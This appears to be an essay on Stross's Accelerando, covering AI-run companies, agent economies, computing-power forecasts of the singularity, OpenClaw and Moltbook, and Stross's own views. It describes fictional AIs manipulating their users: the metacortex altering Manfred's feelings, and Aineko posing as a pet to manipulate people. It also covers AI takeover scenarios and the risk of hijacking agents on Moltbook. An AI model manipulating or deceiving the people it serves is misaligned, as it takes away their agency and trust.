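Manfred's structure would be illegal in many places today. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 it has required new directors to verify their identity. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows only humans on a corporation's board. Limited liability companies have looser rules. Since 2021, Wyoming has let them hand their management to smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out votes or payments automatically.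 This arrangement comes close to regulations written in Python.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may allow a program to control a company that has no human members. An owner could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that makes it follow the program's decisions, and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, it would weaken the laws in Idaho and Utah that deny legal personhood to AI, because an AI could instead control a company, which is already a legal person.

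Running a business well has also been difficult. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model manage a small shop in its office, which humans owned and stocked. The shop lost money in the first month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, but it did better later in the year with better cost-tracking tools.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what an AI would need to pay its own way without an owner. Their condition is that expected revenue, E[R], must at least match operating costs:

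E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. A model at that price would cost $168 to run all week, leaving $32 of the blogging income for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, but they show how thin the margin could be. Qu and colleagues also report a 2025 result in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, though agents have improved a lot since then.

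Unlike Manfred's companies, which have legal identities and follow fairly simple rules, these agents could make complicated plans but would have no legal identity, so they would struggle to open bank accounts. Qu and colleagues expect them to use cryptocurrency instead, because anyone or anything with a wallet's secret key can spend its contents. They would still depend on hosting companies, which could switch them off however much money the agents had.

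### The glasses and the metacortex

Manfred couldn't keep track of all this without his glasses. They show him filtered press releases, block advertisements, translate a German argument at the next table and guide him through the streets. When he finds the dead kitten, he sends software agents to look up arrest statistics and Dutch law on cruelty to animals before deciding whether to call the police. In "Troubadour", the glasses recognise Annette and whisper her name to him.

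Manfred's glasses connect him to his metacortex, which Stross describes most fully in "Troubadour". It borrows time on whatever processors are nearby, including those in Manfred's robot cat. His thoughts pass into it and start new agents, which research things and share what they have learned when he sleeps. In "Lobsters" he also mumbles in his sleep, and only the metacortex can understand him. The neural networks that connect to his brain through the glasses run on a thousand petaflops of distributed computing power, ten times the story's minimum estimate for a human brain. By that measure, most of Manfred's thinking could already happen outside his head.

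This makes it hard to say who is in charge. In "Troubadour", the metacortex uses electrodes in Manfred's brain to make him feel revulsion towards Pamela, to make the divorce easier. His agents report that they like Annette, and he isn't sure how far to trust the feeling. He sometimes feels like a puppet. An assistant that changes what its owner wants can satisfy him without helping him, and he would have trouble noticing.

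Other people can also use the glasses against him. When Pamela assaults him at the end of "Lobsters", she resets them and feeds him scenes of soup kitchens and hospices, with "a fake metacortex to whisper lies at her command". In the sequel "Tourist", a thief in Edinburgh steals the glasses, and much of Manfred's memory goes with them. The loss affects him like a brain injury. He no longer knows why he came to the city and is barely sure who he is.

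Manfred's agents mostly find things out for him and file his patents, and they seldom bargain with agents that work for anyone else. Current research focuses more on what happens when everybody has agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to form their own markets and trade too quickly for people to supervise. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have made American share prices collapse within minutes. A crash could spread more easily between the agents' markets and the human economy if the two were closely connected. To slow the damage, they suggest that agents could use a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

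Tomašev and colleagues also imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. This is much closer to an ordinary market than to Manfred's gifts, and the market could be unequal. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so people who could afford the best ones would have an advantage in competing for the room, and would gain a little in every transaction, perhaps thousands of times a day.

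## The story's takeoff and its use in debates about the singularity

### Boards and babies

Manfred's glasses and his automated companies depend on computing power getting cheaper, and Stross also uses computing power to say when machines will overtake people. On Manfred's first night in Amsterdam, Stross interrupts the story to report that mothers have given birth to 50,000 babies that day, while automated factories in Indonesia and Mexico have made 250,000 motherboards. Each board runs at ten petaflops, or 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he puts at about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a human brain, making that estimate about 10¹⁷.

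- Boards: 250,000 × 10¹⁶ = 2.5 × 10²¹ calculations a second
- Babies: 50,000 × 10¹⁷ = 5 × 10²¹ calculations a second

In the story, machines add half as much computing power as births do, so machine output would have to double once to match births. Stross expects most new "conscious processing power" to arrive in silicon after another fourteen months, the same time the number of microprocessors takes to double in "Tourist". This comparison counts only the computing power added each day. If production kept doubling every fourteen months, machines would need a little over ten years to match the brains of the eight billion people already alive.

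The birth figure is too low by a factor of seven. The United Nations estimates about 132 million births in 2024, or 360,000 a day, and the number was similar when Stross wrote the story. At that rate, the boards would add only a fourteenth as much as births, and the crossover would be about four and a half years away, just over three years later than with Stross's figure.

His board was a better guess, though he expected it too early. In January 2026 Nvidia announced its Rubin processor with a rating of 50 petaflops, five times the story's figure. That rating is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough to run a trained AI model. At the 64-bit precision that scientists use for simulations, the chip reaches only tens of teraflops, a few hundred times less than Stross's board. Even at the 4-bit rating, factories would have to make 50,000 Rubins a day, or 18 million a year, to match the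 story's output of computing power.

The least certain number is the computing power of a brain. Moravec's own estimate was about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a thousandth of Stross's minimum. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed estimation methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match a brain. If so, each board in the story has the computing power of ten brains, and machines are already adding fifty times as much computing power as births.

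Stross repeats the count in "Troubadour", set three years later, with very different results:

| | "Lobsters" | "Troubadour" |
|---|---|---|
| Births a day | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Boards or processors a day | 250,000 | 30 million |
| Calculations a second per brain | at least 10¹⁷ | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Calculations a second per board or processor | 10¹⁶ | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| Time until machines add more than births | 14 months | 10 months |

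In "Troubadour", a day's babies and a day's processors each represent 10²³ MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. That works out to about 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS per brain, some twenty million times the minimum in "Lobsters". This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, which was only a minimum, but the chips have also become 300,000 times faster in three years, when doubling every fourteen months would make them about six times faster. Stross may have slipped by a factor of a million, since the calculation works much better in plain instructions per second. If so, he repeated the mistake in the fourth chapter, where nine billion people supply 10²⁸ MIPS, again about 10¹⁸ each.

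The crossover has slipped too. It was fourteen months away, and three years later it is still ten months away. Stross then allows about ten more years until the solar system has one MIPS of computing power for every gram of its planets, his threshold for the singularity. The planets have a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ grams, so the threshold is 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS. To reach it from the output in "Troubadour", production would have to double about every eight months. In the fourth chapter the number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or just under eight months, so this part of the forecast is consistent.

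### What a count of processors leaves out

Stross counts every new board as if it were part of a mind. A board used only for spreadsheets adds to the total but doesn't bring the singularity closer. Somebody has to write or train a program that thinks, and the hardware figures don't show when that will happen. Uploading would avoid this problem by copying a program that evolution has already produced, which may be why lobsters are among the first new minds in the story.

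The comparison with babies can understate what new hardware adds, because a newborn needs about twenty years of care and teaching before it can do skilled work, while a trained program can run on every suitable board as soon as the factory finishes it. It can also overstate the hardware's contribution, because a board may have plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little memory, or too slow a connection to other boards, to use it well.

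One reader contrasts *Accelerando* with Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* in a comment on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. In Vinge's novel, explorers unknowingly start an ancient program that improves itself and kills them. That catastrophe depends on an algorithm, whereas superintelligence in *Accelerando* arrives after people have built enormous amounts of hardware. If Vinge is right about the cause, counting processors might give no warning, because the dangerous program could run on existing machines.

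### Economics 2.0 and the end of human control

In the later chapters of *Accelerando*, people and companies begin carrying out Manfred's plan to take the planets apart and turn them into computronium, matter rearranged so that it computes as much as physics allows. They put it into shells around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Eight out of ten humans join in, keeping up by running much of their thinking on software agents outside their heads.

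Companies then displace humanity as the dominant power. In the sixth chapter, business law and brain-like computing have combined to produce self-aware corporations, which seem like descendants of the Baby Bills and Manfred's self-directing companies. By the seventh, algorithms known as Economics 2.0 have replaced capitalism. They allocate resources better than any market, but people cannot fully participate without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

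Stross explains this in a leaflet for newcomers to Saturn. The newcomers are simulated copies of historical people, whom far more intelligent beings created from old records and then threw out. The city gives them free food, housing and monster trucks. Murder is "merely stupid" rather than a crime, as is signing a contract with anyone who uses Economics 2.0, but forming a limited liability company is illegal. So Manfred's agalmic economy has arrived for basic goods. It makes Saturn richer than any society the newcomers remember, but Saturn is still a poor backwater compared with its neighbours.

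The most powerful minds in the solar system are the Vile Offspring, posthuman descendants of people and their software. By the eighth chapter they are preparing to dismantle Earth, and everyone who understands this is trying to leave. Stross sets these events about thirty-two years after the singularity, though nobody is sure that one has happened. In the last chapter, human communities live around a dim star that more intelligent beings don't want.

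### Readers who took it as a forecast

The novel won a Locus Award, and some of its first admirers already knew its ideas. *Reading List* (2011), a review on the technology site Fourmilab, calls it a "pure delight" for readers versed in the singularity and nanotechnology. The reviewer thinks the scenario is essentially that of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but praises Stross for imagining side effects. The reviewer points out that many people predicted email but few predicted spam, and considers Stross's sentient, reproducing companies the singularity's equivalent of spam.

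In a 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, Stross named the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed self-improving AI and space colonies, as one of his inspirations. He believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the same list for his own books, so Kurzweil need not have been Stross's source.

The LessWrong post uses the novel as a scenario for a slow takeoff. The poster complains that people who expect a slow takeoff usually describe only its early years, when the world still makes sense to humans. Many of them hope that competing powers will restrain one another and that defensive technology will keep up with attack, so that something like a normal economy survives. The poster thinks this is unlikely but wanted a detailed account of how it might happen, and found that Stross had more or less written one. Stross had no political outcome to promote, which removes one kind of bias, though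 he did need a story that people could follow.

The poster doubts that humans would survive as well as they do in the novel, because a single "grabby" power, one that seizes all the matter it can reach, would be enough to overwhelm the refugees. The poster also thinks Stross neglects an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argues that once all the available matter has an owner, minds that copy themselves without limit must divide a fixed supply, and eventually each has barely enough to live on.

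In the comments, one reader recalls Stross's reason why nobody claims the stars. Economics 2.0 changes so quickly that leaving it even briefly is close to suicide, and by the time a probe reached another star, the economy that sent it would have changed beyond recognition. The reader objects that traders could write a contract whose value depended on a slightly later contract, and so on in a chain until the star was claimed, which would give the star a price today. The poster asks why nobody would behave like the Pilgrims and prefer a small empire of their own to a crowded solar system. These objections are strong because Stross's explanation fails if even one powerful mind leaves.

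### OpenClaw and Moltbook

"Lobsters" gained new readers in 2026 because of an AI assistant whose mascot is a lobster. The assistant, Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw, is a free program that carries out tasks its owner sends it through messaging apps. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reports that it received more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in two months. One owner's copy bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email.

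Moltbook is a social network where such agents post and humans watch. An owner shows the agent a page of instructions, and the agent signs itself up and returns every few hours for more. Willison warned that anyone who took over the site could send instructions to all the agents. The agents swapped technical tips and discussed consciousness, and some took up a religion called Crustafarianism. In *Best Of Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander relays one owner's claim that his agent founded the religion while he slept. Alexander had his own agent join, and it wrote similar posts, but he cautions that a human may have prompted any especially interesting post.

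In May 2026, the user eamag started a Hacker News discussion titled *Accelerando (2005)*, in which readers compared Stross's fiction with current software agents. One said that Manfred basically has a future version of OpenClaw in his glasses. Another replied that OpenClaw mostly leads to dead ends and lost work, so the comparison was like calling a hoverboard a flying car. A third saw the beginnings of Economics 2.0 in a new protocol that lets software agents shop on people's behalf. This last comparison is weak, because people must alter their minds to take part in Economics 2.0 but not to use a shopping agent.

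One reader wondered whether the uploaded lobsters had inspired OpenClaw's name. Steinberger gave a different explanation, without mentioning Stross, when he announced the name in January 2026. He had first called the assistant Clawd, a pun on "claw" and Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic asked him to reconsider. He and the program's users then chose Moltbot, because lobsters moult to grow, but he found that name awkward to say. "OpenClaw" combines open source with the lobster theme.

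A LessWrong user posted a passage, written by Claude, that named "Lobsters" as the earliest fiction to depict the Moltbook scenario. The user had not read the novel and had specifically asked Claude for a close match in "Lobsters". The match isn't very close, because Manfred's agents have no social network of their own. The novel is free online, so it may be in the training data of the models behind Moltbook, but a lobster-themed product is enough to explain the lobster religion there.

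### What Stross thinks of the singularity

Stross has told readers for years that he doesn't share the beliefs they find in *Accelerando*. He wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in 2011 because people who had read the novel kept emailing him as if he believed in the singularity. He admits that he can't prove them wrong, but he expects neither a fast takeoff nor a slow one, although he titled the first part of the novel "Slow Takeoff".

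Stross mainly argues that nobody will want to build an AI like a human. Human intelligence grew out of a body and survived because it helped primates reproduce. People who pay for machines want work done, and they would leave out laziness, mood swings and independent motives. Stross doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about where to go. He borrows an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, that an AI's sense of self could be fixed on the person it serves. It would then treat that person's needs as its own and have no separate self to improve. He predicts machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

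This argument is about what people want. A commenter replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. The argument also doesn't rule out a highly intelligent machine that only serves. Companies have since built very capable AI without copying a primate, and OpenClaw's users like it partly because it acts without waiting for orders.

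Stross thinks the mind may be easier to copy than the body and its surroundings, which people would badly miss. He also expects a religious war over whether an uploaded mind has a soul. In the discussion below the essay, he questions the repeated doubling of computing power behind the calculations in "Lobsters". He argues that chipmakers were close to the limit of how small they could make components, and that stacking layers would produce too much heat without lowering the cost. Chipmakers have kept increasing computing power since 2011, partly by putting more silicon into each processor and using less precise arithmetic, such as the 4-bit arithmetic used to rate Nvidia's Rubin.

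Hanson answered in *Stross on Singularity* (2011) that the essay was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers would agree that designers will leave human failings out of AI and that unmodified uploads will eventually lose out to other minds. They want to know when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and how quickly the economy will grow as a result, and Hanson is right that Stross doesn't answer these questions. Stross said in a comment that he was not convinced the singularity wouldn't happen, only "deathly tired of the cheerleader squad".

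By 2017, Stross had turned to companies, arguing in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, that corporations are "slow AIs", machines that pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. According to Boing Boing (2017), he believes technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers what they have seen in their own businesses. He described companies as already doing harm with human staff, whereas in the novel they have to become self-aware before they displace people.

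A reader in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, objected to comparing companies to a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that converts everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. Companies adapt to customers, competitors and laws, but a paperclip maximiser would adapt too if that helped it to make paperclips. The better distinction is that owners and governments can change a company's purpose, but they might be unable to change a powerful AI's.

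Stross told The Space Review that he worries less about AI enslaving people than about somebody using it "to take away our agency". This is close to what happens to Manfred when Pamela takes over his glasses.

In November 2023 Stross offered a "heartfelt apology" for his part, as a science fiction writer, in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs, as quoted by Werdmuller (2023) in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*. In a Scientific American article the same year, he argues that rich readers have mistaken "cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". His examples include Elon Musk's plans for Mars and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, which takes its name from a Neal Stephenson novel. None of them involves *Accelerando*, so they don't show that anyone used it as a plan.

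The economist Noah Smith replied in *In defense of science fiction* that hardly any of Stross's examples come from dystopias, and that writers usually treat space settlement and longer lives as good. Smith also noticed that Stross makes two nearly opposite complaints: that billionaires missed the warnings in science fiction, which would mean they misread it, and that they absorbed the right-wing politics of its early editors, which would mean they read it correctly. Smith suspects that people mostly choose books that suit the views they already hold.

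Stross calls the billionaires' outlook TESCREAL, an acronym that the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a group of overlapping beliefs, from transhumanism to longtermism. He told AFP that it is what happens when bright former Christians with an interest in technology "reinvent religion". Both the outlook and Christianity promise life after death, but that likeness is not evidence about whether AI will become superhuman. When Stross joined the comments on the LessWrong post, the poster asked how someone could prepare sensibly for the future without seeming religious to him. Stross answered in 2025 that he was a sceptic, and that current AI was a bubble he was pretty certain would burst within months. Investors were still putting large sums into AI in late 2026.

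He also told the LessWrong readers that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than they thought. Its narrator is Aineko, Manfred's robot cat, a superhuman AI that looks like a pet because this makes people easier to manipulate. The survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. On Hacker News in May 2026, cstross warned people never to believe that *Accelerando* is "techno-optimistic or pro-AI", because the human species is extinct by the end.

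The text leaves more room for hope than Stross's summary of it. He told LessWrong that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, but in that chapter he counts at least six billion people, and most of those with bodies still live on Earth, though not for long. In the ninth, he describes the human settlements as rich and varied and says the inhabitants would be recognisable to their own grandparents. A reader who misses the hint about Aineko could reasonably think humanity has escaped.

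Stross is also inconsistent about whether the book was a forecast. In Scientific American he says that science fiction writers are entertainers and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental", but on Hacker News he says that the direction of events was "obvious in the late 90s". A reader who replied found the book valuable because he works out the consequences of limits such as latency, the delay before a signal arrives. This delay is the reason the lobsters get their job on the comet.
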